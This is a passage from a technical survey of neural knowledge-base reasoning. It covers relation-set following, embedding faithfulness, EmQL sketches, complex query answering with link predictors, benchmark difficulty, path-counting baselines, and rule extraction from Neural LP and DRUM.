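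After five hops, the correct cell has a weight of 0.7⁵, or 0.17. The cell one row short and one column to the east has 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.1, or 0.12, because the one wrong step can come at any of the five hops. After eight hops, the corresponding wrong cell ranks first, with 0.066 against 0.058 for the correct cell, even though every hop favoured the correct relation by seven to one.

Cohen and colleagues tested long chains on a 10-by-10 grid, using artificial sentences that describe a route. One recurrent network encodes the sentence, and a second produces the relation weights for each hop and the probability of stopping there. After training on 360,000 sentences, the model reached a Hits@1 of 98.4% at 5 hops and 89.7% at 10. If the model failed at the same rate on every hop, Hits@1 at 10 hops would be 0.984², or 96.8%, so errors grew faster than that.

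The model had to work out the starting cell as well as choose the relations, so not all of these errors come from the choice of relation. In a separate experiment that supplied the starting cell, the score at ten hops was 98.9. Some wrong paths also count as successes, because *north* then *east* usually ends in the same grid cell as *east* then *north*.

The separate experiment compared the reified KB with MINERVA, the reinforcement-learning system. With the four compass relations, every route ends in a single cell, and MINERVA scored slightly higher, at 99.3. Cohen and colleagues then added a *vertical move* (north or south) and a *horizontal move* (east or west), so a route could end in a set of cells. MINERVA's score fell to 34.4 and the reified KB's to 73.6.

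MINERVA's score drops more because, as on MetaQA, it trains towards a single answer. The reified KB's drop of 25 points may come partly from path counts. Far from the grid's edges, six routes of four vertical moves lead back to the starting cell, but only one leads to a given cell four rows away. When the network puts full weight on the right relation, the softmax therefore gives the starting cell e⁵ (about 148) times the probability of the distant cell. The training target gives both cells equal probability, so the loss pushes the network away from the right weights.

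### What an embedding can guarantee

Test scores describe particular trained models. In *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) ask more generally which embedding methods could match a KB exactly. They study methods that represent classes as regions of space, so that each statement is either true or false in the embedding. Their KBs contain facts and an ontology, a set of general rules such as "nothing is both a person and a place".

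Suppose an embedding makes all the statements in a KB true. It is weakly faithful to the KB if every statement it makes true is consistent with the KB, and strongly faithful if every such statement follows from the KB. The false triple (Jackie Brown, stars, John Travolta) contradicts nothing in the film KB, so an embedding that makes it true can be weakly faithful but not strongly faithful. If a KB has no ontology, no triple can contradict it, so every embedding that makes its statements true is weakly faithful.

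Both definitions limit what an embedding may add. A separate property, entailment closure, requires an embedding to make true everything the KB entails. A strongly faithful embedding with entailment closure makes exactly the entailed statements true.

Bourgaux and colleagues prove that, for facts without an ontology, a method can always produce a strongly faithful embedding if and only if it is fully expressive. A method is fully expressive if, for any division of triples into true and false, some choice of vectors and regions reproduces that division. The table shows what each method can do for every consistent KB of the kind it handles, though some results in the first two rows cover only simple ontologies.

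| Method | How it represents a relation | Strongly faithful to facts alone | Weakly faithful with an ontology | Strongly faithful with an ontology | Working program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex geometric models | Convex region in the space of entity pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axis-aligned cones | Set of vector pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ELEm, EmEL++, ELBE | Shift | No | No | No | Yes |
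| BoxEL | Stretch and shift | No | No | No | Yes |
| Box²EL, BoxE | Two boxes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ExpressivE | Parallelogram-like region in the space of entity pairs | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Shifts fail in ELEm for much the same reason as in TransE. ELEm represents each entity as a ball, and a triple is true if the subject's shifted ball lies inside the object's ball. Suppose a KB records that Jackie Brown *features* both Pam Grier, a person, and Los Angeles, a place. The film's shifted ball must lie inside two balls that, under the rule above, cannot overlap. Only an empty ball can lie inside both, and an empty ball lies inside every region. The embedding therefore makes Jackie Brown both a person and a place.

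BoxE avoids this problem by giving each entity a second vector that shifts the entities it appears with. It can represent any set of facts, but it fails on some combinations of facts and rules. Suppose director A made film 1 and turned down film 2, director B made film 2 and turned down film 1, and the ontology includes the rule that nobody makes a film they turned down. BoxE could enforce this rule by keeping the two relations' boxes for directors apart in some dimension. If the box for "made" is the lower one, director A's facts require film 1 to shift directors less than film 2 does in that dimension, while director B's facts require the opposite. Reversing the order of the boxes, or keeping the boxes for films apart instead, leads to the same contradiction.

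A "yes" in the table means that a suitable embedding exists, but training may not find it. None of these methods guarantees a strongly faithful embedding. Bourgaux and colleagues note that strong faithfulness to the facts would prevent an embedding from predicting missing facts. They recommend strong faithfulness for the ontology and only weak faithfulness for the facts, but they found no working program that achieves this. Their definitions cover single statements, and they leave queries for later work.

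### Later systems and a test to run

Few later studies report results on entailed answers. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) describes a standard evaluation that ranks only the hard answers, which require a missing triple. Its query set also leaves out queries with more than 100 answers.

*Query Embedding on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graphs* (2021) tests faithfulness to the KB for triples that carry extra details. Its model was almost perfect when trained on all query types and worse when trained only on single-hop queries. However, the test reused the training queries, so a model could pass by memorizing their answers, even if it couldn't combine the same facts in a new query.

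*Inductive Logical Query Answering in Knowledge Graphs* (2022) also checks whether entailed answers rank above plausible ones. Its measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen entailed answer outranks a randomly chosen plausible one. GNN-QE, a graph neural network trained on complex queries, scored nearly perfectly, even though the KB had gained many new entities since training. But ROC AUC can be high even when all the entailed answers rank between 100th and 1,000th, if the plausible ones rank lower. The paper therefore recommends reporting the mean reciprocal rank as well.

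FIT, a system by Yin and colleagues, again uses vectors with one position per entity. Its matrices hold a truth value between 0 and 1 for every possible triple, supplied by a KB embedding or another link predictor. FIT combines the values along a path with a fuzzy "and", such as multiplication, and typically keeps the best path to each answer. If every stored triple has a value of 1, a chain of stored triples has a value of 1 at any length, and only predicted triples can lower a chain's value. For example, multiplying the values of two predicted triples at 0.9 each gives 0.81. Yin and colleagues prove that FIT is faithful to the KB under certain assumptions.

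To test a system on entailed answers, a reader could proceed as follows:

1. Train the system on every triple in the KB. If it has already trained on only some of them, count as entailed only the answers that follow from those triples.
2. Generate queries with one, two, three and more hops, and some with a hop after an intersection. Keep the test queries out of training, but not the triples they need. Include queries with large answer sets. With 5,000 independent queries of a type, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about 1.4 percentage points.
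3. Run the queries in an ordinary database to obtain the entailed answers. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024), which includes entailed answers in its tests, runs the database engine DuckDB on the known triples.
4. Run relation-set following on the same queries with the correct relation paths. For chains of hops, it should reach exactly the database's answers, so any difference points to a bug.
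5. Rank each entailed answer against the wrong entities only, so that right answers don't push one another down. Report Hits@1, the mean reciprocal rank and the share of queries in which every entailed answer outranks every wrong entity.
6. Score the set of entities after each hop as well as the final answers.
7. Repeat the test with English questions, so that the system has to choose the relation path itself.

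A low score at one hop means that the system has not stored the triples accurately. If the score is high at one hop but falls with more hops, even when the system has the correct path, errors are building up in the vectors. If it falls only when the system has to choose the path, the problem is in reading the question, and a more exact representation of the KB will not fix it.

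## Answering when facts are missing

Relation-set following cannot return Uma Thurman as an answer to the Tarantino question, because no stored triple links her to Pulp Fiction. More training doesn't help, because it only improves the weights on the relations to follow and doesn't add the missing triple.

The best argument for KB embeddings is that they can help when facts are missing. An exact reasoner finds only what the KB entails, and every extra hop adds another triple that might be missing. If a KB holds 80% of the true triples and lacks the rest at random, an answer with a single three-hop path has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of being reachable. Gaps can also produce wrong answers. If the KB has no triple linking Thurman to a Tarantino film, a reasoner that treats missing triples as false would list her among the actors who have never appeared in one. An embedding may place her vector near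 those of Tarantino's other actors and so give the missing triple a good score.

### Chains that stand in for a missing relation

A missing fact can sometimes be inferred from other facts in the KB. If a KB doesn't record an athlete's league, for example, a system can find it by following a chain of relations from the athlete to his team and from the team to its league, as in the random-walk method of Lao and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues used the reified KB to learn such chains for every relation.

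A query in their model is a subject and the relation to predict. Each relation has a learned vector, and a linear map for each hop turns it into weights for the relations to follow. After every hop, the model adds the previous result back in:

**x**ᵗ = follow(**x**ᵗ⁻¹, **r**ᵗ) + **x**ᵗ⁻¹

This lets a long chain cover shorter ones. If **A** and **B** are the weighted mixtures of relation matrices for two hops, the result is **x** + **xA** + **xB** + **xAB**. It contains the starting entity, everything one hop away through either mixture, and everything two hops away through **A** and then **B**. The model adds up the results of up to three chains of up to six hops each, and ranks the entities by their totals.

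Cohen and colleagues tested it on NELL-995 against three embedding methods and MINERVA, the reinforcement-learning system. ConvE scores triples with a convolutional network.

| System | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reified KB | 64.1 | 82.4 |
| DistMult | 61.0 | 79.5 |
| ComplEx | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| ConvE | 67.2 | 86.4 |
| MINERVA | 66.3 | – |

The reified KB scores in the middle of the embedding methods and learns about a twentieth as many parameters as a 200-dimensional embedding table. Cohen and colleagues took the embedding scores from an earlier paper, so small differences may reflect tuning. Still, on this KB, chains of stored facts predict missing facts about as well as embeddings do.

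They also work for entities that were not in the KB during training, because all the learned parameters belong to relations. If an editor adds a new quarterback and a triple naming his team, the vectors gain a position for him and the same chain leads from him to his league. DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE have no vector for him until someone trains one.

However, the KB must contain every triple in the chain. If a quarterback has no recorded team, the chain can't find his league. A chain is also only a generalization, so it can return wrong answers. Following *married to* and then *parent of* often finds a person's children, but it also finds stepchildren. The answers are plausible but not logically entailed, even though every step follows a stored triple. The weights on each hop amount to a soft rule, which systems designed for rule learning try to state explicitly.

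### EmQL's two records of a set

EmQL (Embedding Query Language), the system by Sun and colleagues that did very well on entailed answers, stores a centroid and a count-min sketch for every set. The centroid is the weighted sum of the members' learned vectors and gives the set's approximate location in the embedding space. The sketch holds the exact information, recording the members' weights in a small number of shared counters.

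In the film KB, let the set contain Pulp Fiction with a weight of 1.0 and Jackie Brown with 0.7, and let two hash functions each assign the five entities to three counters:

| Entity | Counter, function 1 | Counter, function 2 | Values read | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp Fiction | 2 | 1 | 1.0 and 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Jackie Brown | 3 | 1 | 0.7 and 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Travolta | 2 | 3 | 1.0 and 0 | 0 |
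| Jackson | 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Tarantino | 3 | 2 | 0.7 and 0 | 0 |

Function 1's counters hold 0, 1.0 and 0.7. Function 2 puts both films in its first counter, which holds 1.7. Taking the smaller of each entity's two readings recovers all five weights. A sixth entity, True Romance, would wrongly get a weight of 1.0 if function 1 assigned it to counter 2 and function 2 assigned it to counter 1, even though it isn't in the set.

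Using more functions makes such errors rarer. Sun and colleagues used 20, with 2,000 counters each in most experiments. Each set then takes 40,000 numbers, while an exact k-hot vector on FB15k-237 takes 14,505, so the sketch saves space only on larger KBs.

To list a set's members, EmQL finds the entities whose vectors have the largest dot products with the centroid, usually the top 1,000. It then multiplies a softmax of those products by the entities' weights in the sketch, so an entity must be both near the centroid and present in the sketch to be listed.

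EmQL performs a hop by retrieving triples. Each stored triple has a vector that joins the embeddings of its relation, subject and object. EmQL builds a query vector from the centroids of the relation set and the entity set, with zeros in place of the object, and retrieves the triples that match it best. It then checks their subjects and relations against the sketches and adds up the scores for each object. The objects form the next set, with its own centroid and sketch.

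The procedure described so far finds only objects of stored triples. To find plausible answers too, Sun and colleagues replace the final sketch with one that returns 1 for every entity. For the Tarantino question, the original sketch gives Thurman 0. Without it, she can rank highly if her vector lies near the centroid of the actors that EmQL did find. They suggest using the original sketch to distinguish entailed answers from plausible ones, since it should contain only the entailed ones, but they leave testing this to later work.

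#### Where the representation fails

A centroid describes a set badly if its members are unlike one another. Sun and colleagues give the example of {kangaroo, ashtray}. Suppose kangaroo is at (1, 0) and ashtray is at (0, 1), so their centroid is (0.5, 0.5). Each has a dot product of 0.5 with the centroid, but an unrelated entity at (0.7, 0.7) has a dot product of 0.7. In a large KB, enough unrelated entities may lie between the two to push both out of the top 1,000, and the sketch cannot restore entities that EmQL never checks. Unions cause this problem most often because they can join any two sets.

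Intersections have a smaller flaw. EmQL multiplies two sketches counter by counter, and Sun and colleagues state that the product is exactly the sketch of the intersection. It isn't, because entities that share a counter add cross terms. If two sets give two such entities the weights a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, the product is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

Only the first two terms belong in the intersection. For example, the sets {Pulp Fiction} and {Jackie Brown} have no common member, but function 2 maps both films to counter 1, so the product at that counter is 1 instead of 0.

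This rarely matters, because cross terms can only raise a counter and EmQL takes the smallest of an entity's counters. Function 1 gives the two films separate counters, so both products are 0 and EmQL correctly reads 0 for both films. A reading can be wrong only if, under every function, some other member of the two sets shares the entity's counter. If each of 20 functions has more than twice as many counters as the two sets have members, the chance of that is below one in a million for any one reading.

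#### Scores on missing facts and on questions

To test generalization, Sun and colleagues hid some triples and asked queries that the remaining ones could not fully answer. These are the Hits@3 scores on FB15k-237:

| Query type | Query2Box | EmQL | EmQL without sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 46.7 | 37.7 | 43.1 |
| Two hops | 24.0 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| Three hops | 18.6 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| Intersection, then a hop | 10.8 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
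| Union of two sets | 23.9 | 8.7 | 15.3 |
| Average of all nine types | 26.8 | 35.8 | 35.5 |

EmQL's average was also higher on NELL995 (46.8 against 30.6) and slightly higher on FB15k (49.5 against 48.4), even though it was trained on only single hops and intersections and used 64 numbers per entity to Query2Box's 400. The sketches, which accounted for most of its lead on entailed answers, add only 0.3 points to the average here. They lower the score on one-hop queries by 5.4 points, probably because they restrict EmQL to triples about the exact subject, even though triples about similar subjects might help. The low union score is due to the mixed-set problem. EmQL scored 94.7 on entailed unions, where it kept the final sketch.

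Sun and colleagues then put EmQL into the question-answering models in place of the reified KB. The table gives Hits@1:

| System | MetaQA, 2 hops | MetaQA, 3 hops | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reified KB | 81.1 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| EmQL | 98.6 | 99.1 | 75.5 |
| EmQL without filtering | – | – | 65.2 |

These gains are smaller than they look because EmQL removes the question's own entity from its MetaQA answers, and the reified KB model in the table doesn't. With the same step added, the reified KB scores 95.4 at two hops and 79.7 at three hops, where it is still 19 points behind EmQL. TransferNet later reached 100% on three-hop questions by following stored triples, so closing the gap didn't require embeddings.

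On WebQuestionsSP, EmQL differed from the older system in almost every way. It searched a much smaller subset of Freebase, with 1.35 million triples instead of 43.7 million and at most 100 objects for any subject and relation. It used BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent the questions, while the older system averaged word vectors. It could also filter a set by a further fact, for instance keeping only the women among the people in a marriage. Without filtering, EmQL scored 65.2, below the 69.6 of Amazon's baseline, which kept the reified KB.

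Neither question set tests missing facts in this setup, because the KBs contain the answers. The case for using EmQL to fill in missing facts therefore depends on the generalization scores.

### Searching over predicted links

Another approach, used in FIT, keeps the step-by-step search but scores the triples missing from the KB with a link predictor, usually a KB embedding.

*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020) introduced CQD (continuous query decomposition), which trains the predictor only on single triples. For the Tarantino question, one version scores every entity as a film he directed, keeps the best few, and then scores every entity as a cast member of each. Another version uses gradients to adjust a vector for the unknown film until both links score highly. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* presents a later variant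 that tunes the predictor on four types of complex query, which make up at most 30% of the usual training data.

GNN-QE also processes a query one hop at a time. At each hop, a graph neural network gives every entity a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Training on complex queries teaches the network to compensate for missing links.

QTO (query computation tree optimization) fills its matrices in the same way as FIT, which extends it to more kinds of query. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Scalable Neural-Symbolic Search for Complex Query Answering*, describe how. Suppose the predictor's softmax over possible objects of (Pulp Fiction, stars, ?) gives these shares:

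| | Travolta | Jackson | Thurman | Grier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax share | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Truth value | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Softmax shares add up to 1, so a film's several stars can't all score near 1. QTO therefore multiplies each share by the number of stored objects and divides by those objects' total share, which here means scaling by 2 ÷ 0.70. It then caps the results at 1 and sets the stored triples to 1. The path from Tarantino through Pulp Fiction to Thurman scores 1 × 0.80 = 0.80.

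Full matrices need a lot of memory. Fei and colleagues' method, NLISA, uses quick embedding scores to pick a few thousand candidates for each unknown in the query, then searches only among those. The mean reciprocal ranks below, multiplied by 100, are for hard answers to nine types of query without negation. CQD, QTO, FIT and NLISA use the same link predictor. ConE is a query embedding method that represents sets as cones.

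| Method | One hop, FB15k-237 | Three hops, FB15k-237 | Average, FB15k-237 | Average, FB15k | Average, NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConE | 41.8 | 11.0 | 23.4 | 49.8 | 27.2 |
| CQD (gradient version) | 46.7 | 6.2 | 21.9 | 46.9 | 28.8 |
| GNN-QE | 42.8 | 11.8 | 26.8 | 72.8 | 28.9 |
| QTO and FIT | 46.7 | 12.8 | 27.4 | 72.5 | 33.4 |
| NLISA | 46.6 | 12.3 | 27.0 | 71.1 | 33.5 |

NLISA answers queries faster than QTO and gives up very little accuracy. It answered 86 queries a second on FB15k-237, compared with 31 for QTO, and 20 on NELL995, compared with 3. A faster and slightly less accurate version also ran on a Freebase subset with 409,829 entities, where it scored 58.9 and QTO ran out of memory. The quality of the link predictor matters more than these differences between search methods. When Fei and colleagues gave NLISA a better predictor, its average score rose by about 5 points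 on FB15k-237 but fell slightly on FB15k.

Search can also handle queries that a chain of sets can't. "Who acted in a film directed by their own spouse?" forms a loop, because the film's director must also be the actor's spouse. FIT tries every assignment of entities to the loop, which takes exponential time in the worst case. NLISA picks the locally best entity for each unknown in turn. It was about 50 times faster than FIT and scored about 95% as high, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best assignment, and the benchmark loops are short.

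In a separate paper, Fei and colleagues extended this search to questions whose answers are pairs or triples of entities, which NQL cannot return. If the right pairs are Tarantino with Pam Grier and Tony Scott with Christian Slater, ranking directors and actors separately can't rule out Tarantino with Slater. Their method, NS3, uses the separate rankings to select promising entities and then scores the combinations. On FB15k-237, it examines about 8,000 of the 210 million possible pairs. Its Hits@10 on new queries with two or three unknowns was 17.6 on FB15k-237, 47.2 on FB15k and 28.0 on NELL995. FIT, adapted to rank each position separately, scored 6.4, 14.1 and 16.6.

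#### What a reader can still check

*Neural-Symbolic Message Passing with Dynamic Pruning* (2025) says that models of this type give "interpretable answers to complex queries". In QTO, the path to an answer is interpretable. A reader can see that Thurman's score came through Pulp Fiction, look up the stored *directed* triple, and identify the *stars* link as a prediction that needs checking elsewhere. But the reader can't see the reason for the 0.80, because it comes from the predictor's vectors.

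Readers can't tell from the truth value alone which links are predictions. If Thurman's softmax share were 0.36 and the stored actors' total were 0.60, her rescaled value would be 1.20, which QTO would cut to 1. Her predicted link would then count as fully true, just like a stored one, even if it were false. A system should therefore label each link as stored or predicted. The values also aren't probabilities, because the rescaling depends on how many objects the KB stores.

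When a method prunes candidates, an answer can be missing either because it was scored as false or because it was never evaluated. NLISA, for example, hides this difference by giving every entity outside its shortlist a score of zero. Fei and colleagues add that NLISA's faster way of computing truth values may represent stored facts slightly less well than QTO's full matrices.

### How many links are really missing?

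Most benchmark scores for complex queries measure a simpler task than the query types suggest. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted the links a system must predict to reach each hard answer, using the route with the fewest missing links when there were several.

One example query asks which actor performed in a film that was shot in New York City and released on Blu-ray. Reaching Andy Serkis through *King Kong* requires predicting three missing links, while reaching Kirsten Dunst through *Spider-Man 2* requires predicting only one, because the other two are in the training data. Both answer the same complex query, but finding Dunst tests little more than the ability to predict a single link.

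On FB15k-237, between 86.8% and 98.3% of the query-answer pairs for multi-link queries other than simple unions need only one predicted link. The scores for three-hop queries show how much this matters:

| | All pairs | One missing link | Two missing links | Three missing links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 100% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| CQD | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| CQD-Hybrid | 11.0 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
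| ConE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| QTO | 15.6 | 15.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The overall score is almost the same as the score for pairs with one missing link. QTO clearly scores highest on those pairs, but ConE does better when two links are missing. The last column covers too few pairs for its ranking to mean much.

The imbalance follows from how researchers build the benchmarks. In FB15k-237, they hide a random 6.6% of the triples for testing. If a three-hop answer has one path and at least one of its links is hidden, the chance that all three are hidden is 0.066³ ÷ (1 − 0.934³), or about 0.16%. Gaps in real knowledge bases are less evenly spread. Most people in Freebase have no recorded place of birth, so a question that depends on two people's birthplaces will often be missing both facts.

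Gregucci and colleagues built CQD-Hybrid to measure the value of stored links. It differs from CQD only in giving links in the training data the highest possible score. This raised the three-hop score on FB15k-237 from 7.8 to 11.0 and the score for an intersection followed by a hop from 20.7 to 24.0. Much of the apparent progress on complex queries can thus come from storing the KB accurately, which relation-set following does without training.

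They then created harder versions of the benchmarks, marked +H, with equal numbers of pairs at each level of difficulty. For three-hop queries, 10,000 pairs have one missing link, 10,000 have two and 10,000 have three. QTO's score for intersections of three sets fell from 54.6 on the old FB15k-237 benchmark to 10.1 on the new one. No method was best on most query types.

CQD-Hybrid also did worse than plain CQD on some of them. For intersections of two sets on the new FB15k-237 benchmark, it scored 6.0 and plain CQD scored 11.3. A likely reason is that CQD-Hybrid can rank a wrong entity with one stored link and one doubtful prediction above a right answer that needs two good predictions. A stored link counts as 1, so the wrong entity can score 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 while the right one scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

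One of their corrections is open to question. For "or" queries, they removed answers that meet only one of the two conditions, which raised GNN-QE's score on these queries from 16.2 to 40.7, close to its one-hop score. But a film released in Norway is a correct answer to "released in Norway or had a make-up artist in the crew", even if it had no make-up artist. The remaining answers meet both conditions, so a system can find them through either one, which makes the queries easier.

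### Counting paths without learning

*Counting Still Counts*, a study from November 2025, tested whether neural methods do better than simple counting on the harder benchmarks. Its baseline, which involves no training, loosens the query until the stored triples produce matches, then ranks entities by the number of matching paths.

In the study's example, the question is where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, and the KB lacks both facts needed to answer it. The method replaces Judge with "anyone" and counts the paths from any player, through a team, to a place. The United States and Canada get five paths each, Mexico three, and France and Spain one each. To break the ties, the method counts everything located in each country, which puts the United States (100) ahead of Canada (80) but leaves France and Spain tied at 50. It then ranks those two by their total number of incoming links.

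Because the first step drops Judge's name, the ranking would be the same for every player. It uses the relations in the query and ignores the entity that the query is about. The table compares its mean reciprocal rank with those of learned methods on the harder FB15k-237 benchmark:

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Intersection of two sets | Intersection of three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
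| Path counting | 31.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| ConE | 41.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| CQD | 46.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| GNN-QE | 42.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| QTO | 46.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| NLISA | 46.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

At three hops, none of the learned methods in the table is more than 0.1 points ahead of path counting, which ignores the entity named in the question. CLMPT, another learned method that Gregucci and colleagues tested, did slightly better, with 4.7. The learned methods are well ahead of path counting on single links and usually on intersections, where path counting ignores two or three named entities instead of one.

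The study concludes that neural methods do not consistently outperform path counting. This is correct for the group as a whole, but the best of them, QTO, scored higher than path counting in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven query types and three KBs, sometimes by a wide margin. One of the KBs, ICEWS18+H, consists of political events, with the earliest 80% of triples used for training and the latest for testing. On intersections of three sets in this KB, QTO scored 25.0 and path counting scored 1.0. Predicting later events was still hard, and QTO's one-hop score fell to 16.6.

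The top answers from path counting and the neural methods also overlapped little on complex queries. To test whether combining them could help, the study used whichever ranking scored better on each query. Compared with QTO alone, this raised the three-hop score on FB15k-237 from 3.8 to 5.6 and the score for intersections of two sets on NELL995 from 15.6 to 23.6. These gains are an upper limit, because choosing the better ranking requires knowing the right answers. Any second ranking that sometimes beats the first would also produce some gain in this test. For a usable system, which would not have the answers, the study suggests using the path counts when they leave few ties and the neural method otherwise.

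## Extracting rules from a trained model

The weights that the reified KB's model learns for predicting missing facts amount to soft rules, but people can't easily check a rule that exists only as a set of weights. Written out, a rule has a head, which is the fact it derives, and a body, which lists the conditions:

uncle(x, y) ← brother(x, z), parent(z, y)

Here x is y's uncle if x is the brother of some z who is a parent of y. An expert can read this rule, try it on difficult cases and delete it if it is wrong. But that only helps if the model's predictions follow the rule.

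A system that searches the KB for rules directly and answers with them needs no extraction step, because the rules are the model. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) describes AMIE, a program that builds rules by adding one condition at a time. It keeps a rule if the rule predicts enough known facts (its support) and if those facts make up a large enough share of its predictions (its confidence). Because KBs have gaps, AMIE can ignore predictions that the KB has no relevant facts to check against. If a rule predicts that someone speaks English and the KB lists no languages for that person, the prediction counts neither for nor against the rule. On YAGO2, a KB of about a million facts, 30% to 40% of the predictions from AMIE's rules were correct.

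Differentiable rule learners instead train weights by gradient descent and extract the rules afterwards. The extracted rules can then differ from the model.

### Rules as products of matrices

Neural LP, which Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in 2017, uses TensorLog's relation matrices but learns which relations to follow. For each relation it has to predict, it learns a weight for every relation at every step. A two-step model for *uncle* computes

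score = **x** (**a**₁[1]**M**₁ + **a**₁[2]**M**₂ + …) (**a**₂[1]**M**₁ + **a**₂[2]**M**₂ + …)

where **x** is the k-hot vector for the starting person and **a**₁ and **a**₂ hold the weights for the two steps. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of relations. To extract rules, a program multiplies the weights along each pair, calls the result the rule's confidence, and lists the rules whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

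*DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) shows that this form produces wrong rules along with right ones. Suppose training finds two correct rules for *uncle*, the one above and one for uncles by marriage, with the body husband(x, z), aunt(z, y). Suppose also that the first step gives *brother* a weight of 0.6 and *husband* 0.4, and the second gives *parent* 0.6 and *aunt* 0.4.

| Rule body | Confidence | Correct? |
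|---|---|---|
| brother(x, z), parent(z, y) | 0.36 | Yes |
| brother(x, z), aunt(z, y) | 0.24 | No, x could be y's father |
| husband(x, z), parent(z, y) | 0.24 | No, x is y's father or stepfather |
| husband(x, z), aunt(z, y) | 0.16 | Yes |

Both wrong rules rank above the rule for uncles by marriage. With any weights, the confidences of the two right rules have the same product as those of the two wrong rules, so at least one wrong rule scores at least as high as the weaker right one. Sadeghian and colleagues prove more generally that if a single product of this kind learns two rules of length three with no condition in common, it also learns at least two mixtures of them, each with a confidence at least as high as that of the weaker rule.

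Sadeghian and colleagues' model, DRUM, adds up several such products, each with its own weights. One product can then represent *brother*, *parent* and another *husband*, *aunt*, without mixing relations from the two rules. They prove that one product per rule is enough to represent any set of rules with any confidences, but training may not find the right weights, and their experiments used only three or four products. DRUM also includes an extra relation that links every entity to itself, so that a product of three steps can represent a shorter rule.

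On a KB of family relationships, one of Neural LP's top three rules for *son* was that a person's brother is also their son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this mistake to the condition *brother*, which also appears in the top-ranked rule. The explanation is plausible, but their theorem covers only rules of the maximum length, and this rule has one step. They also asked two computer science students, who didn't know which system had produced which list, to find the first wrong rule in each ranking. For *sister*, DRUM listed 10 correct rules before the first mistake and Neural LP listed 3. For *father* the counts were 5 and 2, and for *uncle* both systems listed 6.

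Like the reified KB's chains, these rules work for entities absent from training. When Sadeghian and colleagues tested only on such entities in FB15k-237, Hits@10 was 29.1 for DRUM, 28.0 for Neural LP and 0.5 for TransE.

The students judged whether the rules were true of families, but they couldn't judge whether the rules matched the models' predictions.

### When two flu patients count and one doesn't

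A faithful rule set derives exactly the facts the model predicts on every dataset, so it is sound (nothing extra) and complete (nothing left out). In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) found that the rules extracted from Neural LP can be unsound and incomplete. They criticized earlier work for claiming without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model.

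Wang and colleagues, whose example of Alice's flu illustrated these terms earlier, studied DRUM. It predicts a fact when the fact's score exceeds a threshold. Take a DRUM model with one product, a threshold of 1.5, a weight of 1 on *contact* at the first step and a weight of 1 on *diagnose* at the second. Its score for "Alice has flu" is the number of flu patients she has met. The obvious rule to extract is

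diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z), diagnose(z, y)

which has a confidence of 1 × 1 = 1.

| Flu patients Alice has met | Model's score | Does the model predict flu? | Does the rule derive flu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No |
| Bob | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bob and Carol | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Including the rule makes the rule set unsound, because the rule derives flu from meeting Bob alone. But without it, the set is incomplete, because no rule explains the prediction when Alice has met both patients.

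Writing the conditions twice, with z₁ for one patient and z₂ for the other, doesn't help, because two Datalog variables can stand for the same person and Bob can fill both places. No Datalog program can match this model. Suppose one did, and let Carol be someone the program doesn't mention by name. The program derives Alice's flu when she has met Bob and Carol. If we replace Carol with Bob in every fact, each step of the derivation still works, so the program derives Alice's flu from her meeting Bob alone, which the model does not predict.

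Wang and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound if their confidence threshold is at least as high as the model's prediction threshold (Theorem 1). A single match of such a rule lifts the score above the prediction threshold, and nothing can lower it again because no weight is negative. With any lower confidence threshold, the rules can be unsound. Wang and colleagues also prove that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program (Theorem 2), in a proof that again merges two entities.

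The cause is path counting, which relation-set following shares. For every fact,

score = the sum, over all rules, of the rule's weight × the number of ways its body matches

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a prediction that none of them supports alone. Datalog can express this when the evidence comes from different rules. For example, if a symptom and a contact each add 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8, one Datalog rule can require both. But if the evidence comes from several matches of the same rule, Datalog can only test whether a match exists, not how many there are.

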